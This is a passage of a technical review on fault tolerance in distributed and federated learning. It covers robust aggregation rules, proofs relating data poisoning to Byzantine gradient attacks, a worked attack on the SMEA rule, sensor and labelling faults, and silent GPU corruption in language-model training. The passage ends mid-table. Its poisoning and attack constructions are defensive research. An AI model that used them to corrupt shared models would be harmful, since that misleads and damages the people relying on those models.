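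Packet losses also cluster. Ma, Qu and colleagues cite measurements in which short bursts of traffic cause over 90% of the losses in data centres, whereas Weintraub's proofs assume independent losses at a constant rate. With 64 workers and independent losses of 10%, the chance of losing every copy of a piece of the gradient is $10^{-64}$. A congested switch can routinely cause such a loss, which leaves the server with nothing to average. When artificial bursts deleted 60% to 90% of the packets in single rounds, DBLP's final accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.6 points below that of the strict limit, which resent packets until nearly all had arrived and took four to six times as long in those rounds. However, there were few bursts, and most of training was outside the critical phases.

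Rare, large errors are the clearest reason to combine averaging with some protection against outliers. The median does better than the average even under moderately spiky noise. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, the median has half the variance of the average. If a flipped exponent bit slips past the checksum, the model may be useless before an opposite error can offset it, even if such errors have zero mean. Limiting the size of received values stops such an error with almost no drawbacks, and averaging can still handle the ordinary noise.

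## Does following the protocol limit the harm a faulty worker can do?

A worker with wrong labels or a miscalibrated sensor still computes a true gradient, only on bad data, which limits what it can send. Peng and colleagues rely on this limit when they defend averaging, while the worst-case approach ignores it. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Kairouz and colleagues had already written that direct control over updates "strictly enhances" an attacker's capability. They added that the Byzantine model might be too strong for data poisoning, which would leave room for a more tailored defence.

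A rule that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands bad data. The open question was how much harm a worker's restriction to bad data prevents.

### Bad data can imitate a steady attack

In some systems it prevents almost none, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user $k$ has a model $w_k$ of their own and the server keeps a shared model $w$. Training minimises

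$$\sum_{k} \mathcal{L}_k(w_k) + \lambda \sum_{k} \lVert w - w_k \rVert^2$$

The first sum fits each personal model to its user's data, and the second pulls the personal models and the shared one together.

Suppose the model is a line through the origin with slope $w$, and four honest users with plenty of data have slopes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The shared slope is the average over all users. A fifth user who wants it to be −1 needs a personal slope of −9.2, the same number as in the attack on the plain average. The user can get this slope with unmodified software by submitting enough data points whose labels are −9.2 times their inputs. An accident can also shift the shared slope. If the fifth user's software records labels ten times too large, that user's slope is about 10 and the shared slope is 2.84 instead of about 1.

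The general proof first shows that if a gradient attack settles to a steady value, the attacker can replace it with a fixed personal model that produces the same gradient. It then shows that the attacker can label enough data with that model for the system to learn it. The proof requires convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also requires that any user who supplies enough data gets the model those data describe, whatever the others submit. Linear and logistic regression have this property. Deep networks generally do not, but the theory covers an attacker who targets only the last layer of a pretrained network.

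In a test with handwritten digits, one attacker tried to make the shared model read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. The poisoning attack worked with 2,000 artificial images against 60,000 honestly labelled ones. But the server in this system adds up the gradients without any robust rule. The gradient attack failed when Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance in the second sum with the plain distance, which limits each user's influence.

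### The same worst case for training error

Two years later, much the same group made the comparison with a robust rule in place. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) asked whether defending against arbitrary updates is "an overkill" if workers can only have bad data. They concluded that it is not. Let $G^2$ again limit the variance of the honest workers' gradients, and let $\mu$ measure how sharply the loss curves. If $f$ workers hold arbitrary data, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

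$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$$

The trimmed mean with worker momentum reaches the same order even if those $f$ workers send arbitrary vectors. The number of rounds it needs also matches the lower bound, apart from a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves.

The lower limit arises, as in Peng's analysis, because corrupted data are hard to tell from unusual data, and bad data do not have to be extreme to do harm this way. The two papers are compatible because Peng and colleagues get a good result for averaging only when faulty workers deviate about as far as unusual honest ones, while Farhadkhani's group puts no limit on the bad data.

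The 2024 paper also covers errors spread thinly over all workers, which is what careless annotation usually produces. If $b$ of the $s$ examples on every worker are corrupt, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between the gradients of one worker's examples, the best achievable error is of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu} + \frac{b}{s}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

The second term does not depend on how much workers differ. If they differ a lot, so that $G^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$, corrupting all the data on 10% of workers does more harm than corrupting 10% of the data on every worker.

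### A gap on new data

A model with a low loss on its training data can still do badly on new data. The difference between its loss on new data and its loss on the training data is the generalization error. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that arbitrary updates harm generalization more than bad data does.

Their main tool is uniform stability. Take the honest workers' data $S$, replace a single example to get $S'$, and train once on each. The training algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair,

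$$\sup_{z}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S);z) - \ell(A(S');z)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell(A(S);z)$ is the loss of the trained model on a data point $z$. In words, one example can change the expected loss on any data point by at most $\varepsilon$.

Stability limits the generalization error because a training example and a fresh one from the same source are interchangeable before training. If we swap them and train again, the new model does as well on the fresh example, on average, as the original model does on the training example. The two training sets differ by one example, so by stability the two models' expected losses on the fresh example differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Averaging over all training examples shows that the generalization error is at most $\varepsilon$.

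Without faulty workers, replacing one of $ns$ examples changes the average gradient by at most $2B/(ns)$, where $B$ is the greatest length a gradient can have on any valid example. If the loss is convex and the learning rate $\eta$ is small, the rest of the step never moves the two models further apart. After $T$ rounds, they are therefore at most $2\eta BT/(ns)$ apart, and their losses differ by at most $2\eta B^2T/(ns)$.

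Faulty workers add to this. Boudou's group analysed SMEA, the rule that averages the $n-f$ most mutually consistent updates, and found the following additions, up to constant factors:

$$\text{bad data: } \eta B^2T\,\frac{f}{n-f} \qquad\quad \text{arbitrary updates, } f \ge \tfrac{n}{3}\text{: at least } \eta B^2T\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

For 15 workers, the two factors are:

| Faulty workers | Bad data, $f/(n-f)$ | Arbitrary updates, $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ | Ratio |
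|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

With bad data, the extra instability comes from which workers the rule selects. One changed example can make the server swap up to $f$ of the workers it averages for others. Each gradient has length at most $B$, so the swap changes the result by at most $2Bf/(n-f)$. The workers that stay in the selection, including those with bad data, all compute gradients of a convex loss, so their gradients do not drive the two models apart. This argument fails for arbitrary updates. Only the $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee then applies, and it allows the server's result to lie up to $\sqrt{\kappa}\,B$ from the honest average in each of the two runs.

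Boudou and colleagues point out that bad data add no instability to plain averaging, because it doesn't select among its inputs. But they warn that its training error can be unlimited if the bad data are arbitrary.

Stability only gives an upper limit on the generalization error, which could be much smaller. But they constructed a case where the generalization error is exactly the change in loss divided by $4(n-f)$, whatever the faulty workers do. The full gap between bad data and arbitrary updates then also appears in the generalization error, and the ratio of the two errors grows like the last column of the table.

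They also simulated such a case with 15 workers, one example per worker and five rounds, and varied $f$ from 1 to 7. With the worst possible bad data, the measured error stayed close to the theoretical limit, which rises from 0.026 for one faulty worker to 0.31 for seven. Arbitrary updates caused a much larger error at every $f$. The simulation confirms the calculation but provides little evidence about ordinary training, because the data and the attack were designed for this test. Earlier experiments on realistic datasets had also found lower test accuracy under arbitrary updates than under label flipping, but weak poisoning attacks could have explained the difference.

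### How the attack works

The attack in the proof uses the loss $\ell(w;z) = zw$, whose gradient is $z$ for every model $w$. Valid examples lie between $-B$ and $B$. With 15 workers, five of them faulty, it runs as follows:

1. Five honest workers have only examples equal to $B$, and the other five have only examples equal to $-B$. Their average is 0 and their variance is $B^2$.
2. The faulty workers all send $2B$. Together with the five workers at $B$ they have a variance of only $B^2/4$, so the server selects these ten and discards the five at $-B$. The average is $1.5B$, more than any real gradient.
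3. In the second run, one example on one worker is 0 instead of $B$. The faulty workers notice that this worker's update is slightly smaller and switch to an enormous value. The server now discards them and averages the ten honest workers, whose average is almost 0.

In the first run the model moves by $1.5\eta B$ in every round, while in the second it hardly moves. After $T$ rounds, the two losses differ by about $1.5\eta B^2T$. If the faulty workers merely had bad data and each worker held many examples, the difference could not exceed $1.0\eta B^2T$.

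The faulty workers use two powers here. They send out-of-range values, which no real gradient could take, and they react to what another worker sends. Either power is enough to exceed the limit for bad data. For example, faulty workers that stay within the valid range can send $B$ in one run and $-B$ in the other, and the server follows them both times. Faulty workers that never react can send a fixed value just under $3B$. The server accepts it in the first run, but the changed example tips the selection and the server discards it in the second. For this arrangement of honest workers, with many examples each, the differences are:

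| What the five faulty workers can do | Difference in loss, in units of $\eta B^2T$ |
|---|---|
| Have fixed bad data | at most 1.0 |
| React, with values in the valid range | 2.0 |
| Send a fixed out-of-range value | almost 2.0 |
| Send out-of-range values and react | almost 4.0 |

Noise can interfere with the attackers' reaction to the changed example, because they have to infer from noisy updates whether it is there. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study this effect when honest workers add random noise to their updates to protect privacy. Mild noise hardly hides the example, but it spreads out the honest updates, so the server accepts more extreme values and the instability grows. Once the noise is well above the order of $B\sqrt{T}/s$, the attackers can no longer detect the example reliably,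 and the instability falls. In tests with seven workers, one to three of them hostile, the generalization error rose and fell in the same way. The privacy settings used in practice typically fall in the range where noise increases the instability.

### Why training error shows no such gap

An analysis of training error measures, in each round, how far the server's result lies from the average of the honest workers' updates. Faulty workers can already imitate an honest minority by using bad data, and under a good robust rule, sending arbitrary vectors does at most a constant factor more damage. The proofs assume that the honest workers' loss is smooth but assume nothing about the faulty updates, so knowing that those updates are real gradients does not strengthen the results. A stability analysis instead compares two complete training runs, so it matters whether a faulty worker behaves the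 same way in both.

The two groups also made different assumptions about data. In the 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues, honest workers draw a fresh example in every round, roughly like a phone that trains each day on newly typed text. Training loss is then the same as loss on new data, so there is no separate generalization error. In Boudou's analysis, workers reuse a fixed dataset, more like a hospital that goes through the same records hundreds of times.

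### Where accidental faults fall on this scale

The stability proofs cover bad data and arbitrary updates but do not treat accidental faults separately. Placing them between the two is an inference from the proofs that no published theorem supports.

Faulty data gives a worker neither power. A mislabelled image produces a real gradient, and the mistake does not depend on what other workers send. A sensor may drift over time, but its drift does not change when somebody replaces an example on another worker, so the limit for bad data should still apply. The exception is data outside the valid range, such as pixel values in the wrong units, which can make a worker's gradients far longer than $B$ even though the worker follows the protocol. The worker's software could prevent this by rejecting such inputs before training.

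Computation and link faults can produce out-of-range values, but those values don't depend on what other workers send. These faults therefore belong in the table's row for a fixed out-of-range value, but they are very unlikely to do as much harm as that row shows. With one example per worker, changing an example from $B$ to 0 changes the selection only if the five faulty workers all send about the same value, between $2.6B$ and $3B$. With 100 examples per worker, the range is only about $0.004B$ wide. The server discards much larger values, such as the $10^{38}$ that a flipped exponent bit can produce.

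A defective chip can still react indirectly, because it receives the shared model in every round. If it miscalculates only for certain inputs, a tiny difference between two models can determine whether the error occurs. This resembles the attacker's switch, except that nobody chose the trigger or the result.

An attacker who can only poison data may not belong with the data faults either. Boudou's limit applies to bad data that are fixed before training starts, but Kairouz and colleagues point out that a malicious user who takes part in many rounds can change the training data along the way. Such a user sends only real gradients but can react during training, which doubles the possible difference in the example.

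### When fewer than a third are faulty

The proof that arbitrary updates are worse by more than a constant factor requires $f \ge n/3$. When $f < n/3$, the faulty workers and one half of the honest workers together number fewer than the $n-f$ workers the server selects. Any selection that includes all the faulty workers must therefore also include honest workers from both halves. This raises the selection's variance, so the faulty workers have to send less extreme values to be selected.

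For this range, Boudou and colleagues describe an attack that adds instability of order $f/(n-2f)$, which is less than twice the factor for bad data, $f/(n-f)$. Their upper bound for arbitrary updates is much higher, of order $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$. They conjecture that $f/(n-2f)$ is the true order for SMEA. If so, the instability from arbitrary updates and from bad data differs only by a constant factor.

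Faulty workers that break the protocol can still do more harm than bad data, by a constant factor. If they push the model in opposite directions in the two runs, the values from the proof give a difference of about 0.31 for one faulty worker among 15, compared with at most 0.14 for bad data, in the same units as before. For three faulty workers, the figures are 1.33 and 0.5.

With one faulty worker among 100, bad data can cause a difference of at most 0.02. The worst case for arbitrary updates is between 0.04 and 0.41, but nobody has proved exactly where. Most accidental faults probably affect far fewer than a third of the workers, which is the range where the theory is least complete.

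## What faulty sensors and mislabelled data do to a shared model

Proofs about bad data have to cover the worst possible data, but most sensors fail in a few ordinary ways. A sensor can stick at one value, read too high or too low by a constant amount, drift slowly from the truth, pick up random noise, or deliver nothing. Each fault affects a worker's update differently.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong update

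A model with two parameters is enough to show the differences. Suppose it predicts a quantity $y$ from a sensor reading $x$ as $wx+b$, and the correct relationship is $y=x$. Healthy readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and the shared model is already correct, with $w=1$ and $b=0$. If a faulty sensor delivers $x'$ instead of $x$, and the loss is half the squared error, one example has the gradient

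$$x'-y \;\text{ for } b, \qquad (x'-y)\,x' \;\text{ for } w$$

A healthy worker's gradient is zero here, so any nonzero gradient in the table comes from the fault. The last column shows where training settles if one worker in ten has the fault and the server averages the workers' gradients.

| Fault | Mean gradient for $b$ | Mean gradient for $w$ | Spread for $b$ between examples | Final shared model |
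|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | $0.98x-0.05$ |
| Drift from 0 to +1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.29 | $0.97x-0.05$ |
| Stuck at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | $0.98x-0.05$ |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | $0.98x$ |
| Dropout, stored as 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $x$ |

An offset pushes $b$ the same way in every example. Drift eventually does the same, but the first updates are nearly correct, so a check at the start of training would not detect it. A stuck sensor also pushes $b$ steadily unless it sticks at the average reading.

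Sensor noise averages out in the gradient for $b$ but not in the gradient for $w$, where the wrong reading appears twice and the error is multiplied by itself. One noisy worker in ten lowers the slope only to 0.98. If all ten are noisy, the slope falls to 0.8, and adding more equally noisy workers leaves it there. Sensor noise can therefore do lasting damage that noise on a radio link does not. But if the sensor supplies the value to be predicted instead of the input, noise only adds variance, while an offset still shifts $b$.

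Dropout alone only leaves the worker with fewer examples and less weight in the average. It can do harm when software stores missing readings as zero, which has the same effect as a stuck sensor. Zero is harmless in the table because it is the average reading, but 0 °C in a heated greenhouse would be far from the average.

Labelling errors follow a similar pattern. Random mistakes mostly make a classifier less confident, while consistently swapping two categories shifts its predictions in one direction, within the limits Peng's group calculated.

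### Sensors that measure the same thing

Before federated learning, engineers who combined sensor readings had an easier problem, because their sensors usually measured the same quantity. Each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value. *Functional Characterization of Fault Tolerant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks* (1991) points out that the intervals of any two correct sensors must overlap, since both contain that value. If two intervals do not overlap, at least one sensor is faulty.

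Brooks and Iyengar (1996), in *Robust distributed computing and sensing algorithm*, built on earlier solutions to separate good sensor data from bad. In the Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, each of $n$ sensors, of which up to $f$ may be faulty, does the following:

1. It sends its interval to all the others and collects theirs.
2. It splits the covered range wherever an interval begins or ends, and counts how many intervals cover each piece.
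3. It discards every piece that fewer than $n-f$ intervals cover.
4. It averages the midpoints of the remaining pieces, weighted by their counts.

Ao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*, give an example with five sensors, of which the fifth is faulty. The first sensor has the interval 2.7 to 6.7 and receives 0 to 3.2, 1.5 to 4.5, 0.8 to 2.8 and, from the faulty one, 1.4 to 4.6. At least four intervals cover the pieces from 1.5 to 2.7, from 2.7 to 2.8 and from 2.8 to 3.2. The estimate is

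$$\frac{4 \times 2.1 + 5 \times 2.75 + 4 \times 3.0}{13} \approx 2.63$$

The four healthy intervals overlap only between 2.7 and 2.8, so the true value must lie there and the estimate is slightly low. The faulty interval also contains the true value, so in this round nobody could identify the faulty sensor. If the sensor had sent 9 to 10, its interval would have overlapped no other, exposing it as faulty.

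Ao and colleagues focus on a sensor that is Byzantine in the strict sense, meaning that it sends different values to different neighbours. With plain averaging, such a sensor can make the results of two healthy sensors differ by any amount. The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm limits this difference. For five sensors with one faulty, its limit is 69% of the limit for an earlier interval method by Keith Marzullo.

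Federated workers seldom have this redundancy. Two hospitals treat different patients, so their updates can disagree even when both are correct. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, four honest clients had engines that failed in different ways, and averaging their models barely improved on each client training alone on its 50 engines. Yet according to *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025), training systems typically exclude clients with "non-standard" devices as outliers, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

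### Radio sensors that guess

One federated experiment is close to the classical setting. Kułacz (2023), in *Spectrum Occupancy Detection Supported by Federated Learning*, trained models to decide whether a radio channel is in use. A transmitter and a receiver in a laboratory supplied real signals, which Kułacz shuffled and split into five equal parts to simulate five sensors. A broken sensor reported at random whether the channel was occupied. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the sensors.

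| Broken sensors | Logistic regression, alone | Logistic regression, federated | Neural network, alone | Neural network, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 92.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 96.5 |
| 1 of 5 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 90.2 | 96.3 |
| 2 of 5 | 78.2 | 94.2 | 77.8 | 96.3 |

Federated averaging lost little accuracy, even with two of five sensors broken. The table's widening gap between federated averaging and sensors working alone exaggerates the benefit of federated averaging, because the figures for sensors working alone include the broken ones. A sensor that guesses is right about half the time, which accounts for most of the decline in those figures. A healthy sensor working alone would still be about 93% accurate with logistic regression, so it would gain one or two percentage points by joining the others.

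Random answers are also an especially mild fault for this model. Logistic regression trained on them has coefficients near zero. Averaging one such model with four good ones shrinks all the coefficients by about a fifth, which does not move the decision boundary. A miscalibrated receiver would move it. Kułacz did not test this, since all the data came from one receiver, but warns that even small differences in received signal level could be critical.

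### Camera traps with wrong labels

Huang, Sohail and colleagues (*Keep It Simple*, 2023) studied small federations in rural New Zealand, where power and networks are unreliable. They used plain federated averaging throughout. Their first concern was whether it would tolerate faults with so few workers, since each faulty worker makes up a large share of the total.

The tests of bad labels and wrong settings used photographs from camera traps in Wellington, which take a burst of three pictures when something moves. The full collection has about 270,000 images from 187 locations in 17 categories, and about a quarter are empty. Citizen scientists and ecologists labelled them, so even the labels treated as correct probably contain some mistakes. Performance is measured by AUROC, which is how well the model ranks examples that belong to a category above those that do not. Guessing gives 0.5 and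 a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Workers in training | AUROC after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 15 with correct labels | about 0.90 |
| 8 with correct labels, 7 mislabelled | 0.86 |
| The same 8, with the 7 others removed | about 0.88 |

Bad labels at seven sites, nearly half the workers, lowered the model's score by only 0.04. Excluding those sites recovered 0.02, which may be partly chance, so even a server that identified every mislabelled worker would gain little by excluding them. The rest of the loss remained because exclusion also removed the sites' correct data. *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025) reports a similar result for dental X-rays, where excluding one client with manipulated data brought a small gain.

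Huang and colleagues attribute the robustness to their low learning rate of 0.0001, which keeps every worker's changes small. Their optimiser, Adam, probably helped too, because it rescales each step so that a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. Bad labels can still send an update in the wrong direction, but they can hardly make it larger.

One worker with a wrong learning rate can ruin a shared model even when all the labels are correct. Huang and colleagues tested this in a federation of six workers by raising one worker's learning rate step by step. The final AUROC stayed around 0.88 up to a rate of 0.004, forty times the normal value. Above that rate it never exceeded 0.5, so the model did no better than guessing. This was far more damage than bad labels caused at seven of 15 workers. Because the fault is in the computation, limiting the length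 of each update should contain it much better than checking the labels.

Wrong labels and a high learning rate do more damage together. When one of six workers had wrong labels, raising its learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered the final AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85, and training took longer to settle. The higher rate alone had no visible effect on the final result. A tenfold rate makes the worker's update roughly ten times larger, so its wrong labels count for more in the average.

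### Weed detectors that drop out

The second application was a robot that finds weeds in pasture with a near-infrared camera. Of the three sites, A had 60,072 samples, B had 30,240, and C had 6,232 and only one of the three weed species. Models trained at a single site reached at most 70% accuracy at A, 60% at B and 40% at C. The federated model reached 94% after 2,000 rounds and 96% after 10,000, compared with 99% for a model trained on all the data in one place.

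Huang's group then made one site at a time drop out at random. When site A took part in 75% of the rounds, accuracy barely changed. When it took part in 25%, accuracy fell by less than 15%, and most of that loss came as participation dropped from 50% to 25%. Dropouts at B or C lowered accuracy by less than 5%. The loss was larger when the missing site had more data and more classes.

They also tested links that failed in one direction only. When a site could not upload its model, accuracy fell by less than 4%. Failed downloads did more harm, probably because a worker that misses the new shared model continues from an old one and uploads the result, which pulls the average back towards an earlier state. A failed upload only removes that worker's contribution. Engineers commonly let a robot with a low battery receive data but not send any, and these results suggest that this is safer than the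 reverse.

Huang and colleagues recommend federated averaging for rural networks with unreliable equipment and non-technical users. Their results support this for every fault they tried except the high learning rate. However, the weed data had only four classes, and two of the three sites had all four.

### When the missing worker has unique data

Losing a participant does more harm when no other participant has similar data. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, simulated between four and ten organisations that trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The organisation with the most data took part in only two of 20 rounds, either at the start, in the middle or at the end. The model improved each time this organisation joined, but the improvement disappeared within a few rounds after it left, so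 taking part at the end helped more than taking part at the start.

A participant's crash can also hide the damage it does to the model, because participants test the model on their own data and the crashed participant's data is missing from the test. If the model is 80% accurate for three organisations and 50% accurate for a fourth of equal size that has crashed, the server measures 80%, although the true average is 72.5%. Stricker and colleagues found such overoptimistic results whenever labels differed strongly between participants. In one milder case on CIFAR-100, losing the largest participant cut the test set from 4,311 images to 1,850, but every class was still present and the measured quality hardly changed.

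*Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality in cross-silo Federated Learning* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026), a follow-up, added two tabular datasets and two of solar-power measurements, with up to eight participants and 30 rounds. Evaluation without the missing participant overstated the model's quality for all these kinds of data. A participant that took part in the first two rounds and returned for the last two repaired more of the damage than one that joined only at the end, but the model was still worse than one from an uninterrupted run.

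A participant's return did not always improve the shared model. On census records with two classes, the returning participant had the most data, nearly all from one class, and its late return made the model worse. When each organisation had a class that no other had, the timing of the return made no difference. In one CIFAR-10 run, the model was best when a particular healthy participant was absent, because that participant's data differed greatly from the rest. A low contribution is therefore poor evidence that a participant is faulty.

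In both studies, only one participant failed at a time. Stricker and colleagues expect several simultaneous failures to do more harm, but did not test this.

### Malfunctions with the names of attacks

Experiments with more severe faults often borrow them from security research. Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Don't Reach for the Stars*, name faulty sensors and broken data pipelines as causes of corrupted updates. They simulate three "malfunctions", in which a worker adds Gaussian noise to its model's parameters, reverses the sign of its update, or sends random parameters. They describe the first two as attacks and intend only the third to resemble a technical failure. Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, also list sign flipping among their attacks.

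Calling a simulated failure a sensor fault makes no difference to the arithmetic, but it affects what we can conclude about sensors from the results. No common sensor fault reverses an update, although a sign error in the software could. Noise in a camera's pixels also passes through training before it reaches the parameters, and by then it is no longer independent random noise.

With that reservation, the larger study, *Beyond Parameter Space* (Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay, 2026), shows how the choice of rule depends on the number of bad workers. Eight workers trained a classifier on handwritten characters from FEMNIST. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

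| Bad workers | Noise: average | Noise: Krum | Sign flip: average | Sign flip: Krum | Random: average | Random: Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 85.6 | 70.5 |
| 2 | 84.7 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 21.4 | 70.9 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 69.2 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 |
| 6 | 25.0 | 70.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 66.2 |
| 7 | 31.2 | 70.1 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 4.2 | 35.4 |

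With one or two bad workers, averaging was more accurate than Krum under all three malfunctions. With four, it was less accurate under all three, and flipped signs had ruined it by then.

Krum's results at the bottom of the table are surprising because its proof requires a majority of sound workers. With seven of eight workers noisy, it still reached 70%, probably because independent noise sends the bad models in different directions, so each lies farther from the other bad ones than from the clean one. Flipped models resemble each other, and with six of them Krum picked from the wrong group. It apparently failed because the bad workers agreed, more than because of their number alone.

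The same fault can also affect different models very differently. In this study, the small handwriting network remained stable when the noise was half as large as the parameters, while a much deeper network for detecting tumours in tissue slides became unstable when the noise was 1.5% as large. The slides came from five hospitals with different scanners, which makes training less stable even without added noise.

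Kirilenko and colleagues added strong noise to the training images of 30% of their 20 clients, as a faulty sensor would, and tested on clean images. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.3% to 53.3% on images of skin lesions from six medical centres. On FEMNIST it fell from 74.0% to 72.4%, which is within the variation between runs. The best of their own methods, which give less weight to clients that seem unreliable, reached 82.7% on CIFAR-10 and 62.0% on skin lesions. Image noise evidently does more than add variance that averaging removes, at least when it is this strong and the task depends on fine detail.

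Researchers created the faults in all these trials, even where the underlying data were real. Injected faults make comparisons clean, but they usually start at full strength, stay the same and affect workers chosen in advance. A camera in the field, for example, may fog up only on cold mornings, when different animals are about, so its errors are linked to what it is supposed to measure. The federations were also small, with three to 20 workers in the tests for which numbers are given above, so each fault had a larger effect on the shared model than it would among thousands of phones.

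### Faults that many workers share

Most of these experiments keep the faulty workers in the minority or make their errors independent, but neither condition is guaranteed outside the laboratory. If 100 sensors fail independently, each with a probability of 5%, the chance that half or more are faulty at once is below $10^{-37}$. If 60 of them come from one production batch with a 5% chance of a common defect, the chance of a faulty majority is about 5%. Weather can also cause faults in all the cameras in a valley at once, and a software release can do the same to every phone that installs it. Ao and colleagues add network errors, which alter the data of every sensor whose messages pass through the affected region.

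When several workers share a fault, a robust rule can be less accurate than a plain average. Suppose that five workers should send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.1. The first three have the same miscalibrated sensor, which lowers each of their updates by 0.6, so the server receives 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.3. The plain average is 0.74, the median is 0.5, and Krum, set to allow for one fault, returns 0.4. The median and Krum are further from 1.1 because they follow the faulty majority and treat the two correct updates as outliers.

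If all five sensors have the offset, every rule is off by 0.6. Testing the model on the workers' own data may not reveal the error, because the test data contain it too. In the two-parameter example, an offset of 0.5 on every sensor gives the model $x-0.5$, which fits all the workers' readings perfectly and predicts correctly as long as every sensor keeps its offset. The error appears when somebody replaces the sensors or uses the model with a correctly calibrated sensor.

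An operator therefore needs some data that do not share the fault, for example from a few instruments that were calibrated separately or made by a second manufacturer. Releasing new software to a small share of the phones first limits any bug it introduces to a minority of them, and lets the operator compare the two groups before updating the rest.

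## What silent hardware errors do to a training run

A worker with accurate sensors and correct labels still sends a wrong update if its processor miscalculates. When the hardware gives no sign of the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. It is a particular concern in data centres, where thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) may train one language model for months and a single wrong number can spread to all of them.

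### Causes and frequency

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent defects to manufacturing and wear. Some chips are defective when made but pass their tests, and others have weak spots that fail early in use. Ageing slows transistors until a signal arrives too late and the circuit stores the wrong bit. Radiation can flip a bit in a healthy chip, but that error does not recur.

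*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months, a further 10% within six months and the remaining 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time.

Error-correcting memory misses most of these faults because it protects stored data, not calculations. It keeps extra bits with each stored number, typically enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. If a processor multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the memory stores 13 with matching extra bits and later returns it unchanged. In the GPUs that Zheng's group examined, the memory's error counts were unrelated to the corruption, and temperatures and clock speeds looked normal.

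*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, which equals about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so counts of interruptions probably miss most cases. According to ZenML's summary of Meta's research, silent corruption occurs at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors from cosmic rays.

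A defective GPU can work correctly most of the time. Lei's group repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on such a GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. It made these errors only when the inputs were in certain ranges. Such faults are easy to mistake for software bugs. In one case, ByteDance engineers ran the same training ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped at varying steps in six runs and was normal in the other four.

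### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same language model on both. Their software fixed the order of all operations, so healthy machines produced results identical to the last bit, and any difference had to come from a hardware error.

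The researchers measured the errors at three levels. To study submodules, they compared the faulty machine's output with a healthy machine's at every attention block, which combines information from different words, and every feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. They then overwrote the faulty result with the healthy one, so that no error reached the next block. To study the gradients of single steps, they let errors run through a whole step, then copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one. To study the effect over a whole training period, they left the errors uncorrected.

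The table shows results for six machines. The second column gives the highest share of wrong values in any type of submodule computation. The third gives the largest average error of the wrong values, as a multiple of the correct value, and the last compares the length of the gradient error with that of the correct gradient.

| Machine | Wrong values | Largest relative error | Worst gradient error |
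|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 7,680 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1,120 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.016% | 7,392 | 3.7% |
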